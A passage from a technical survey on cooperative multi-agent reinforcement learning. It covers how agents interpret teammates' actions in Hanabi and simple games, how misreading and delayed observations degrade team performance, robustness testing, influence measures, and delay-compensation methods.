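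Hayler and colleagues also used a game with a heavier penalty. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for Bob, who earns the team 10 points if he names the right animal and loses it 10 if he doesn't. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5. If they have agreed what the light means, a correctly read signal scores 5 points more than removing the wall, and a misread one scores 20 points less than a correctly read one, so the two options break even when the probability of misreading is 0.25. If they have agreed nothing, Bob can only guess, so the probability of misreading is 0.5 and Alice should remove the wall.

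### Random actions during training

Reinforcement learning itself makes actions harder to interpret. Agents have to try random actions to discover good ones, but each random action makes their behaviour less informative to teammates. If the signaller holds card 1 and plays A only as an experiment, the observer infers card 2, replies accordingly and earns nothing. After enough of these failures, the team can learn that signals are unreliable before it has learned to use them. Hu and Foerster note that Bard and colleagues, in their early Hanabi experiments, avoided the problem by turning exploration off after a short initial phase. The agents then had less opportunity to discover better conventions.

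The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) of Foerster and colleagues randomises whole rules instead of single actions. At every step, a network acts as the imaginary coordinator from decentralised control and draws a rule for the acting player. In the card game the signaller has nine possible rules, since each of two cards can lead to any of three actions. All players use the same random seed, so they draw the same rule. If the rule is "C with card 1, A with card 2", the signaller follows it exactly, and an observer who sees A knows that the signaller holds card 2. The team can try a different rule in the next game.

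An action then rules out every private observation for which the rule prescribes a different action, and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. In two-player Hanabi there are about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands at the start, too many to list. BAD therefore keeps a separate belief for each card and estimates the update from a sample of hands, using 3,000 during training and 20,000 in the final test.

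The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) of Hu and Foerster gives teammates an extra input during training, so it needs neither an explicit belief nor shared random rules. Each agent chooses an action to execute, which may be random, and a greedy action, which it currently considers best. Teammates observe the executed action and receive the greedy one as the extra input. Suppose the signaller holds card 1 and its greedy action is C, but it plays A to explore. The observer sees both actions, so it knows the card is 1 and can choose the reply that suits card 1 and A, which gives a payoff of 10 whichever card the observer holds. After training, exploration stops and the executed action is the greedy one, so agents use the observed action for both inputs and don't have to send extra information.

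In the card game, SAD averaged 9.97 points over 100 training runs. The same learning method without the extra input averaged about 9.5, as did BAD. Since BAD also decodes actions exactly, blurring cannot be the only reason for falling short of 10. For example, an average of 9.5 could come from a quarter of the runs ending with the safe strategy and the rest with the convention, but the average alone isn't enough to confirm this.

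In five-player Hanabi, SAD averaged 22.06 points over 13 training runs, compared with 21.18 for the strongest baseline, and its share of perfect games rose from 2.3% to 7.2%. With three players, there was no significant difference. The table gives the best reported run of each method. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they all come from games in which the players saw every action correctly.

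| Method | Players | Average out of 25 | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best learner of Bard and colleagues | 2 | 22.73 | 15% |
| BAD | 2 | 23.92 | 59% |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 2 | 24.08 | 56% |
| Best learner of Bard and colleagues | 4 | 21.57 | 2% |
| SAD | 4 | 23.81 | 41% |
| Implicit Channel Protocol | 4 | 24.91 | 91% |

Foerster and colleagues also report an average score of 24.17 for BAD under a looser rule that lets a team keep its points after losing its last life.

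Among BAD's agents, a hint of red or yellow usually meant that the teammate's newest card was playable, and the teammate played it next in over 80% of cases. After a hint of white or blue, the teammate discarded its newest card more than a quarter of the time. An agent that mistook blue for red could therefore play a card it was meant to discard, and lose a life.

### A fixed code for hints

In Wang and colleagues' Implicit Channel Protocol, a fixed table assigns a message to each hint. Agents must learn when to send a message and which one to send. In one version of the training, exploration can make an agent send a message at an odd moment, but the table still determines which action carries it.

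One way to build the code is to draw the table at random before training and let the agents learn what to say with it. The other is to train them with a direct message channel, then remove the channel, map its messages to actions and continue training. The best Hanabi agents combined the second approach with a trick from puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat. The trick lets one hint carry a separate message for every teammate.

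Suppose there are eight possible messages, numbered 0 to 7, and the sender wants to give message 3 to Ana, 5 to Ben and 6 to Cleo. The sum is 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so the sender gives hint number 6. Ana can see Ben's and Cleo's cards and applies the same strategy to them, so she knows that their messages are 5 and 6. She subtracts their sum, 11, from the hint number, 6, gets −5, and adds 8 to get her own message, 3. Ben and Cleo work out their messages the same way.

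The 91% rate of perfect games compares with 41% for SAD. The gap in average scores is much smaller because no team can exceed 25 points and some deals make a perfect game impossible. The 91% comes from the best of more than three training runs. A hand-designed strategy combined with search had already averaged 24.96 points.

The codes also helped in two simpler games. In the first, three agents each had to guess their own hidden digit from hints about the segments of a digital display. They needed about 8.6 steps with a random code, compared with 12.4 for the baselines. In the second, agents on a grid had to find goals that only their teammates could see, and they scored 2.17 times as much as the baselines.

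The literal content of a hint matters even when the code is fixed. Wang and colleagues shuffled the Hanabi table in six ways and retrained only the agents' choice of actions. The scores varied, and some improved, because the same message was now paired with a different literal hint.

### Why clean training does not prevent misreading

BAD and SAD remove the noise that agents create during training. They don't correct for a faulty sensor in use, and neither paper tests one. In the card game, for example, an agent trained with perfect observations learns that signalling scores 10 points, so it keeps signalling even if the observer misreads three actions in ten. If every misreading scores zero, the team averages 7 points, when it could score 8 by playing safe.

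The observer is also overconfident. Its training rewarded treating each signal as certain, so it has no reason to weigh a signal against other evidence. The exact error-free update is undefined for an action that the policy never prescribes, because every history gets probability zero and the formula becomes 0/0. A neural network will still choose a reply in that case, but its training offers little guidance.

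Leaving the exploration noise in would not solve the problem, because a random action and a misreading need different replies. If the signaller plays B by accident, the right reply is b, which scores 8. If the signaller plays A and the observer misreads it as B, replying b scores 0. An agent that has only seen B when it was really played will probably reply b in both cases. Every misreading then scores 0, and the break-even point is 0.2 however the misreadings are distributed. To learn the right response to a misreading, agents would need training in which observations are sometimes wrong.

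In longer games, a single misreading can also affect later readings. BAD's players all draw the same rule because they calculate the same public belief. If Ana misreads a hint, her version of that belief changes, and at the next step she may draw a different rule from her teammates. She can then decode their next action wrongly even if she sees it perfectly. BAD mixes 1% of a simpler belief, based only on literal hints and card counts, into each estimate, so a misread action cannot reduce the true card's probability to zero. Foerster and colleagues added this for stability, but it does not make the players' beliefs agree again.

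*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) provides the closest available measurement, which is of how much Hanabi players rely on conventions. It calculates the chance that each card played would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, then subtracts the actual failure rate. The difference grew from 1.6 percentage points for level-1 agents, which learn to read hints literally, to 21.7 for level-5 agents, with each level able to infer more than the last. It was 26.2 points in games between people on an online platform whose community teaches conventions. When level-5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the difference was 40 points. Those plays are sound only because the hint means more than its literal content, so misreading a hint would probably do the most damage there.

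### Why a denser code can lose more

A denser code conveys more information per action. The argument that this makes errors more harmful is based on arithmetic, since Wang and colleagues did not test their code with misread hints.

A dense code has fewer unused actions, so the observer can detect fewer misreadings. Suppose there are eight possible hints and a misreading is equally likely to turn the right one into any of the other seven. A code that uses four of them conveys two bits, and four misreadings in seven produce a hint that nobody would have sent, which the observer can discard and keep its old belief. A code that uses all eight conveys three bits, but every misreading produces a valid message with the wrong meaning. If the sensor mostly confuses similar hints, a designer could give those hints the same message so that confusing them does no harm, but each hint could then convey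 less. Signals that travel through a continuous physical system, such as a shared load, involve the same trade-off, with the distance between signals playing the role of unused hints.

Another weakness of the hat code is that three teammates depend on the same hint. If only Ana reads 7 instead of 6, she decodes message 4 instead of 3, and the others are unaffected. But if the sender gives 7 instead of 6, or everyone makes Ana's mistake, all three messages shift by one. If each wrong message tells its receiver to play an unplayable card, the team can lose three lives and end the game with zero points. Ana can also decode the wrong message after reading the hint correctly if she misreads one of Ben's cards, because she needs his message to calculate her own.

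The hat code can still be worth using when errors occur. If each of the three receivers independently misreads one hint in ten, all three decode it correctly only 73% of the time, compared with 90% for a hint meant for one player. But the hat code still delivers an average of 2.7 correct messages per hint, against 0.9, and 0.3 wrong ones, against 0.1. Because both figures triple, the two codes stop being worthwhile at the same error rate if the benefit of a correct message and the harm of a wrong one stay the same. The hat code becomes the worse choice at a lower error rate only if simultaneous errors do more harm than the same errors would do separately.

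An experiment by Fukushima and Puphal suggests that several such losses together can exceed the sum of each one alone. They prevented agents from playing cards in situations where conventions mattered most and made them take their next-best action instead. Blocking plays in one situation lowered the score only slightly, partly because the agents made those plays in other situations. Blocking them in several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the separate losses added up to 0.77. The agents had fewer alternatives left when several conventions failed together. However, all players still saw their teammates' actions correctly, so the experiment leaves out the confusion that follows when one player's record of the game is wrong.

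## Testing how much a team loses when it sees less

The card game's break-even points come from a payoff table that lists every outcome. Most teams have no such table, so a tester has to disturb what the agents see and measure how far the return falls. But a team can score well even if its members never read one another. Such a team loses nothing when its view of teammates gets worse, so a tester could wrongly conclude that its members can still read one another when they see less.

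### High scores without reading

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) uses a prediction game to demonstrate the problem. Four agents are arranged in a ring, and each sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose, and the team earns reward for correct predictions. Teams with a memory averaged 9.97 points and teams without one averaged 9.59. "Blind" agents, trained with no observations, still averaged about 9. The agents had settled on simple patterns that their teammates could predict without looking.

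The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed rules. Every team dropped to between 4.0 and 4.8 points, whether or not its agents could see, which suggests that the sighted agents had hardly used their observations. In another experiment, agents trained from the start with two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with a memory learned to identify the cycle from what they saw, while blind agents failed. The same learning method can therefore produce agents that use what they see of others, but only if the task requires it.

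Standard benchmarks don't always require agents to use what they observe. Tessera and colleagues cite a finding that policies using only the time step could solve many of the original maps in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Fu and colleagues used to test delays. On such a map, a small loss under delay may only mean that the agents weren't relying on what they saw.

### Disturbing only the teammate part

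An observation usually has separate parts for the agent itself, its surroundings and each teammate. To test whether agents read one another, the tester trains the team as usual and fixes its policies. The team then repeats the same episodes while the tester changes only the teammate part, in one of four ways:

- Delay: each agent sees its teammates as they were k steps earlier.
- Blur: the tester adds random error to teammates' positions, or replaces an observed action with a different one with misreading probability ε.
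- Mask: a blank replaces the teammate.
- Shuffle: each agent sees teammate readings recorded at the same step of a different episode. The readings look realistic but have nothing to do with what the teammates are doing now.

Masking needs particular care. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that a neural network may fail when an input suddenly goes blank, even if that input never contained anything useful. They recommend comparing the team with a second one trained from scratch without the input. They were writing about messages, but the same applies to sightings of teammates.

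The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results. All three teams trained with complete observations, except in the row for retraining.

| Condition (invented returns) | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete observations | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Teammate part three steps late | 70 | 89 | 88 |
| Teammate part blurred | 75 | 90 | 87 |
| Teammate part shuffled | 50 | 90 | 86 |
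| Teammate part masked | 45 | 89 | 40 |
| Retrained without the teammate part | 60 | 90 | 88 |
| Random actions | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Team A uses what it observes about teammates and benefits from it. It scores 80 points above random play, and loses 30 of them when retrained without the teammate part of its observations. Shuffling that part instead lowers the score by another 10 points, because a team that trusts false readings does worse than one that has learned to manage without any. Team B probably relies on fixed roles, so its steady scores are not evidence that it can read teammates robustly. Team C's score collapses only when the teammate part goes blank. The team does almost as well after retraining without that part, so the collapse comes from the unfamiliar input and not from lost information.

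A team might also lose as much as Team A under shuffling but score 89 after retraining. Its members use their observations of one another, but they could have learned another way to reach the same return. The retrained version would be the better choice for a designer who expects poor sensors.

Differences of a few points may be chance, since two training runs of the same method can produce different policies. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) compared policies with and without memory by training each method ten times. They paired runs with the same random seed and tested whether the differences within pairs consistently favoured memory. The same design would suit comparing teams trained with and without the teammate part.

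The procedure doesn't work if the observation has no separate part that shows teammates. The drones that carry a load together observe one another only through the load, so masking the load to hide teammates would also hide the task. The tester can instead change what a teammate does, as Zeng and colleagues did when they gave one drone a different controller.

### Measuring influence between agents

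Returns show how much reading is worth, but not who reads whom or when. For that, researchers use mutual information, which is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's action and another agent's next action. Suppose a teammate turns left or right equally often. The mutual information is 1 bit if the observer always turns the same way one step later, 0.53 bits if it does so nine times in ten, and 0 bits if its turns are unrelated to the teammate's.

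Lowe and colleagues point out that instantaneous coordination ignores context, so it can miss cases where the observer does use the signal. In the card game, for example, the observer's reply depends on both the signal and its own card. Over many games, each signal precedes each reply equally often, so the measure is zero even though the observer relies on every signal.

The measure can also be positive when nobody is reading anyone. If two drivers brake for the same red light, one slightly later than the other, their actions share information even if neither has seen the other car. One way to reduce this error is to subtract what an agent's own past already predicts. The 2026 study by Tessera and colleagues does this with directed action information,

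(1/T) Σₜ I(τᵢ,ₜ₋₁; Aⱼ,ₜ | τⱼ,ₜ₋₁),

where τ is an agent's past observations and actions, Aⱼ,ₜ is agent j's action at step t, and T is the length of the episode. The formula gives the extra help that agent i's past provides in predicting agent j's action. It still doesn't prove that j reads i. If one driver sees the light change before the other does, the first driver's past helps to predict the second driver's braking.

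Because the data are limited, estimates of this kind tend to come out above zero even for unrelated agents. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode to get a baseline. Trained teams exceeded it in 30 of 37 benchmark scenarios, but the threshold was lenient. A score only had to beat the baseline's average, which unrelated agents could do about half the time, and a scenario counted if just one agent passed under one of the training methods.

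Another of their measures also subtracts what agent j sees at the moment it acts. If agents randomise independently and act only on their own histories, this measure is exactly zero for every team, because anything that affects j's choice must already be in j's history. The positive values reported for 26 scenarios must therefore come from approximations in the calculation.

The study also found that memory significantly improved the return in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, which is more useful for choosing a benchmark. An agent needs memory to keep track of a teammate that has gone behind a wall, so a scenario where memory makes no difference is probably a poor test of how losing sight of a teammate affects the team.

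A stronger measure, called causal influence, requires an intervention. Lowe and colleagues hold one situation fixed, present the receiver with each possible message in turn, and record how its action probabilities change. They calculate mutual information within each situation, then average over situations. In the card game, causal influence is one bit because changing the signal from A to C changes the observer's reply whichever card it holds. To apply the measure to ordinary actions, a tester should change only what the observer sees. Changing the teammate's real action would also change the world, and the observer might respond to the changed world rather than to the action it saw.

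The intervention also distinguishes signalling from listening. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents with partly conflicting goals, and the agents' messages revealed their own next actions. But in 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, changing the message had practically no effect on the receiver. The link between an agent's messages and its own actions was just as strong when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery. It arose because the same layers of the network produced both, and it almost disappeared when the researchers used separate networks for messages and actions.

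The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) concludes that high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient for listening. This claim is too strong for the simplest measure of influence, which covers only the receiver's next action and so misses a reading that first changes its behaviour ten steps later.

### Three pursuers and a faster evader

*Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) uses both an influence measure and a team whose members trained without seeing one another. Three pursuers chase an evader on a plane whose opposite edges join, so no agent can leave it. Each agent chooses a direction and moves at full speed. The pursuers have no message channel, but they see everyone's position and heading. They earn 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 for each step without one. The evader follows a fixed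 rule that sends it towards the widest gap between pursuers, so pursuers slower than the evader can catch it only by closing the gaps together.

Pursuers that began training at 0.7 times the evader's speed never caught it and had nothing to learn from, so the researchers started them at 1.2 times its speed and lowered the ratio to 0.4 in steps of 0.1. Early in training, the pursuers also gathered experience by running straight at the evader. Each pursuer learned separately, without the shared critic that centralised training often uses.

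The finished team faced three comparisons:

- Greedy pursuers ran straight at the evader and ignored one another.
- Pincer pursuers used knowledge of the evader's rule to encircle it, and adjusted to one another's positions.
- Partially sighted pursuers had the same training as the main team but saw only themselves and the evader.

The main team caught the evader even when it moved at half the evader's speed. The greedy pursuers' success dropped once they were no faster than the evader, and the other two methods failed at 0.8 times its speed and below. The partially sighted pursuers always closed in from the same angles, which suggests that they had learned fixed roles. Pursuers that could see one another also had preferred angles, but changed them when necessary. Because these two teams trained in the same way, the comparison is good evidence that seeing teammates helped.

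Instantaneous coordination reached 0.375 bits per step for the main team and at most 0.15 for the other methods. If pursuers chose between two equally likely directions, 0.375 bits would mean that you could correctly predict one pursuer's next move from another's move 84% of the time, and 0.15 bits would mean 72%. The main team's score rose as the pursuers became slower. At low speeds, influence exceeded its average for the chase in almost 30% of steps, compared with 10 to 15% for the other methods.

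Grupen and colleagues describe these bits as information that the pursuers exchange, but the measure can't show that they exchange anything. At low speeds, even the greedy pursuers, which ignored one another, scored above pursuers that moved at random. In one chase at 0.4 times the evader's speed, the greedy pursuers happened to form a triangle around the evader for 60 steps, and their reactions to its zigzags looked like teamwork. The researchers call this phantom coordination. Some of the main team's 0.375 bits could come from the same effect, so the partially sighted comparison is the stronger evidence.

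A high influence score doesn't show that a team is robust either. The pursuers always saw one another accurately and without delay, and a team that relies heavily on its observations may do worse when they degrade. Tessera and colleagues (2026) added noise to the observations in two simple games, and performance fell further in the game where actions depended more on current observations. Two games are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers warn that strong statistical dependence does not guarantee sensitivity to noise.

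### What 82,620 experiments found

After establishing that a team's members read one another, a tester can measure how the team copes with a wider range of faults. The largest study of this kind is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Mao and colleagues (2025). They tested 34 variants of their learning methods on 18 tasks, with five random seeds and 27 test conditions, for a total of 82,620 experiments. Six tasks involve robotic hands, six involve drones, three involve traffic and three involve voltage control in power grids. All the tests ran in simulation, though the researchers call the environments "real-world" because they model real robots or use real data.

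The 27 conditions are one undisturbed test and two tests for each of 13 disturbances.

| What changes | Forms of disturbance | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise; the most misleading error at each step; errors chosen by a trained attacker | All agents at strength 0.1, or one at 0.2 |
| Actions | Random actions; the worst action at each step; actions chosen by a trained attacker | All agents at strength 0.1, or one at 0.2 |
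| Environment | Changed conditions, such as obstacle size or electricity demand; the worst of 50 runs counts | All agents |

The two tests for each disturbance separate robustness from recovery, which Li and colleagues call resilience. For a policy π and a disturbance u,

robustness = the expected return of π from an ordinary starting state while u is present, and

recovery = the expected return of π from a state that u has produced, after u has ended.

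A team can perform well during a disturbance but badly after it ends, or the reverse. In one task, two drones with slightly wrong observations reached the area around their goals but could not hold their positions. Once the errors stopped, they flew to the goals normally. In another task, extra and larger obstacles caused only minor collisions. The extra obstacles were then removed, and the drones started again from the state they had reached, close to the goal. One accelerated too fast and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. They had seldom started so close to the goal in training.

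The recovery test starts a new episode from the disturbed state. The software clears the memory of recurrent policies when an episode begins, so the test probably removes any false beliefs the agents formed during the fault. An agent that misread a teammate may keep acting on the mistake after its sensor recovers, and the test would probably miss this.

Under mild disturbances, variants that performed better in undisturbed tests also tended to be more robust and to recover better. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. The paper reports that this weakening correlated with the damage at 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for recovery. When actions were disturbed, the pattern became clear only after the researchers excluded one algorithm. Training for a higher undisturbed score may therefore be enough when faults are small, but it is a poor substitute for dealing with severe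 faults directly.

Robustness to one disturbance predicted robustness to another less well when one affected observations and the other affected actions, or when one affected a single agent and the other affected all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generalise across these differences, but their tests show only that the correlations were lower.

The evidence on the number of agents is weaker than the evidence on observations versus actions. The disturbance had strength 0.2 when applied to one agent and 0.1 when applied to all, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of the disturbance's strength. The reported statistics also seem to count each pair of disturbances twice, and correcting this would roughly halve the test values. The difference between observations and actions would probably remain significant, but the difference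 between one agent and all might not.

The study compared three learning algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, and none was clearly best overall. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions. The researchers attribute this to the random noise it adds to its actions throughout training, which is plausible. MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations, which the researchers attribute to their centralised critic. But MADDPG also trains with a centralised critic, so that alone can't explain the difference.

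In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting of the learning method affected performance more than changing the algorithm. The table lists the main average effects on undisturbed performance, robustness and recovery.

| Setting | Average effect | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The critic learns faster than the policy | Helps | Also helps in combination with other settings |
| Keeping the best saved version instead of the last | Helps | The choice uses scores from the disturbed tests |
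| Leaky ReLU, which lets weak negative signals through the network | Helps | Slightly negative in combination with other settings |
| More exploration | Helps MAPPO and HAPPO | Depends on the task for MADDPG |
| One shared network for all agents | Hurts | Helps when agents have similar roles, as in traffic |
| Generalised advantage estimation, which smooths estimates of how good an action was | Hurts | Helps some simulated robots; without it, one robot's return fell from 19,273 to 6,629 |
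| PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets | Hurts | Helps the same simulated robots |

Choosing the best settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and recovery by 60% on average. The settings also improved a training method designed to resist disturbances. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of scores they reported. Because undisturbed performance rose more than robustness, the tuned teams may have lost a larger share of their return when disturbed than the untuned teams did, even though their return was still higher.

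Li and colleagues added noise to each drone's whole observation, so a drone misjudged its own position and its goal as well as its teammates. The drop in performance therefore doesn't show how much the drones depended on watching one another. The study also didn't test delayed observations or teammates that disappear from view.

### A minimum set of tests

A tester who wants to judge a team that coordinates by watching needs at least the following:

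1. **Reference scores.** Measure the return with complete observations, with shuffled teammate readings, after retraining without the teammate part, and with random actions.
2. **Teammate part and whole observation.** Apply each fault to the teammate part alone, then to the whole observation. The first test shows what the team loses by misreading its members, and the second is closer to a faulty camera.
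3. **Single agents and all agents.** Disturb each agent in turn and then all of them together, at the same strength. Agents in different roles can differ greatly. In the card game, for example, only the observer has a signal to misread.
4. **Trained and untrained fault levels.** If the team trained with delays of up to three steps, test it at two steps and at six. For a team that trained only with perfect observations, every fault is untrained.
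5. **Recovery.** End the fault partway through an episode without clearing the agents' memories. Compare the rest of the episode with an undisturbed run from the same start, and count the steps until the team performs as well again.

Testing a team of two similar agents against delay, noise and missing teammates takes 24 disturbed conditions. Each of these three faults is applied to each of two parts of the observation, for one agent or both, at two levels. Each condition gives a robustness score while the fault lasts and a recovery score afterwards. Testers should also report how often the team fails completely, as Hayler and colleagues do.

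## Correcting for delayed observations

Two robots that must meet start eight metres apart on a line. At every step, each measures the gap between them and moves a quarter of that distance towards the other, so with current measurements the gap halves each time. With measurements that are three steps old, the robots reach the same point at step 2, but their sensors still show a gap of eight metres. They move past each other, turn round too late and end up further apart than when they started. In the table, a negative gap means that they have passed each other.

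| Gap in metres at step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap measured three steps late | 8 | 0 | −8 | −10 | −4 | 6 | 12 |
| Only the other robot's position three steps late | 8 | 1 | −2.9 | −2.7 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

### How much delay a group can tolerate

Control theorists call this a consensus problem, because the agents have to agree on a value, here a meeting point. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, calculated the longest delay at which agreement is still possible. In their model, agent i moves with velocity

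ẋᵢ(t) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [xⱼ(t − τ) − xᵢ(t − τ)],

where τ is the delay and aᵢⱼ is the strength of agent i's response to agent j, or zero if i doesn't watch j. Suppose that any two agents respond equally strongly to each other and that the links connect the whole group. All agents then settle at the average of their starting positions if and only if

τ < π / (2λₙ).

Here λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's total response on the diagonal and −aᵢⱼ everywhere else.

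For two agents with a response of 1, the rows of the Laplacian are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2, so the limit on the delay is π/4, or about 0.79 time units. The gap d between the agents follows ḋ(t) = −2d(t − τ). At τ = π/4, a solution is d(t) = cos 2t, which oscillates with constant amplitude. Each oscillation takes π time units, so the delay is a quarter of the period. The agents therefore perceive the gap at its widest just as they meet, and they move fastest at that moment, when they should stop. *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) gives the general result that a network exactly at the limit oscillates forever with frequency λₙ.

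The robots in the table have a response of 0.25 per step, which gives a delay limit of about 3.1 steps. Their swings grow even at a delay of three steps because they move once per step instead of continuously, which adds roughly half a step of delay. With a delay of two steps, they would overshoot but eventually meet.

The simplest remedy is for the agents to move more cautiously and meet later, since halving their response doubles the delay they can tolerate. Watching fewer teammates can also help. With a response of 1 on every link, ten agents in a ring can tolerate a delay of 0.39, but the limit drops to 0.16 if nine of them are linked only to the tenth. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) therefore advises against such hubs. In one of its examples, a formation of vehicles becomes unstable when one vehicle starts to use its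 position relative to an additional vehicle.

Delays that vary are harder to analyse. For agents in a ring, *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* gives the same limit when constant delays differ between links, and a limit about 5% lower when a shared delay changes over time. When delays both differ between links and change over time, the guaranteed limit for ten agents is about sixty times lower. Some of that drop may come from a cautious proof rather than the agents' actual behaviour.

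The limit disappears if each agent knows its own position immediately and only the other's position arrives late. The equation for two agents becomes ḋ(t) = −d(t) − d(t − τ). Swings die out because the delayed term is no stronger than the current one. The robots in the table's last row overshoot by about three metres and then settle. Proskurnikov and Calafiore (2020) prove in *New Results on Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms* that larger groups also reach agreement when delays of this kind are unknown but bounded. The agents can even lose sight of one another for arbitrarily long periods, provided they keep regaining enough contact. However, they may not settle at the average of their starting positions if some agents watch more teammates than others.

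### Remembering past actions

A robot with a slow camera can move from the table's second row to its third by remembering its own movements. It takes the gap the camera recorded and subtracts the distance it has covered since then. The result is the other robot's old position relative to its own current one.

Chen and colleagues introduced delay-aware multi-agent learning in 2020. It adds an agent's queue of pending commands to its policy's input, so the policy can learn this kind of correction. During training, each agent's critic also receives the observations and queues of all the other agents. They tested the method with delayed actions. For delayed observations, the input would hold the agent's recent actions instead of its pending commands.

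Chen and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately in a game where three predators chase a faster prey around obstacles. The table gives the average number of times the predators touched a prey trained without either part.

| How the predators learned | Delay of 0.2 seconds | Delay of 0.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Centralised critic only | 14.9 | 13.5 |
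| Past actions only | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.0 | 19.2 |

The critic mattered more at the short delay, and the past actions mattered more at the long one. The full method's score rises with the delay because the prey's actions are also delayed.

Chen and colleagues ran a more practical test, in which four simulated cars all had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. They estimated a car's total delay at 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, mostly from its sensors, engine and brakes. At ten metres per second, a car travels eight metres in 0.8 seconds, so its policy acts on a position that is eight metres out of date. Cars that ignored the delay succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials at 0.8 seconds, while delay-aware cars learned to cross without crashing.

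In one setting with delays below 0.2 seconds, the delay-aware agents did slightly worse than the others, which the researchers attribute to the larger input making learning harder. A network built for a queue of four commands also can't take a queue of six. The number of possible queues grows exponentially with the delay, but *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) proves that learning need not become exponentially slower for a single agent that sees the full state late. With the paper's algorithm, the reward lost while learning, compared with the best policy under the same delay, grows only as a power of the longest delay.

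For teams, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) proved in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's latest observation and its actions since then are a sufficient summary if no agent's actions affect another's part of the state. When they broke this condition in an experiment, the short summary led to a different best policy. Two people carrying a table break the condition constantly because each one's pull moves the other, so a policy for such a team needs a longer history.

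Sintes and colleagues also found that learning is harder with delayed actions than with delayed observations, although the best policies are equivalent when agents use complete histories. When actions take effect late, standard learning methods tend to credit the wrong action for a reward. The researchers avoided this by training agents with delayed observations, then applying the same policies to delayed actions without retraining. This approach worked in a simulated task where walking robots carry a load together.

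### Reconstructing the present

An agent cannot work out from its own past actions what its teammates have done since it last saw them. Rainbow Delay Compensation, Fu and colleagues' method for handling separate delays for each teammate and object, tries to estimate the present observation with a learned model called a delay compensator. The model's inputs are the delayed observation, the agent's recent actions, information about which parts of the observation are delayed and, in most versions, earlier observations.

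The compensator has two forms, Flash and Echo. Flash produces the whole reconstruction in one pass. Each pass of Echo moves every late part forward by one time step, while a mask keeps the parts that are already current unchanged. In the corridor example, the robot sees its teammate in cell 2, three steps late, and the target in cell 8, two steps late. If Echo predicts correctly, its first pass puts them in cells 3 and 7, and its second in cells 4 and 6. The third pass moves only the teammate, to cell 5. The reconstruction then shows the two one cell apart, instead of the six cells in the delayed observation.

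The compensator learns by comparing its output with the true observation, which the simulator provides. It trains alongside the policy because teammates move differently as the team learns, and a compensator trained only on their earlier movements would predict their later ones badly.

The method also changes how the policy learns, in three ways. First, the critic receives the state without delay. Second, the policy starts training with true observations. In the StarCraft battles, the probability of receiving a true observation fell gradually to zero between steps one million and four million of a six-million-step training run. Third, the policy learns partly from a teacher, which is a policy already trained to handle short delays of one to three steps. It imitates the teacher's choices and its estimates of their value, and this guidance also fades out.

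Fu and colleagues tried guiding the student policy with a teacher that had been trained without delay and used true observations, but this failed. They think the teacher's decisions, though better in themselves, hindered a student that had to act on imperfect reconstructions. The teacher that succeeded received the same reconstructed observations as its student.

### Which parts of the method mattered

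Delay reduced win rates to almost zero in two of the StarCraft battles. Teams that trained and played without delay won 84.8% of battles with five units against six, and 92.0% with six against eight. When their observations of other units were two steps old, they won 0.0% and 0.5%. Training with delay but no correction hardly helped. The table shows win rates under random delays. All teams trained with delays of up to six steps, so the range from three to nine includes delays longer than any in training.

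| Training (win rates in %) | 5 against 6, delay 0–6 | 5 against 6, delay 3–9 | 6 against 8, delay 0–6 | 6 against 8, delay 3–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| True observations at first | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Critic without delay | 15.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Both of these | 79.0 | 45.4 | 68.6 | 7.2 |
| Both, with Echo | 80.2 | 66.9 | 78.8 | 27.5 |
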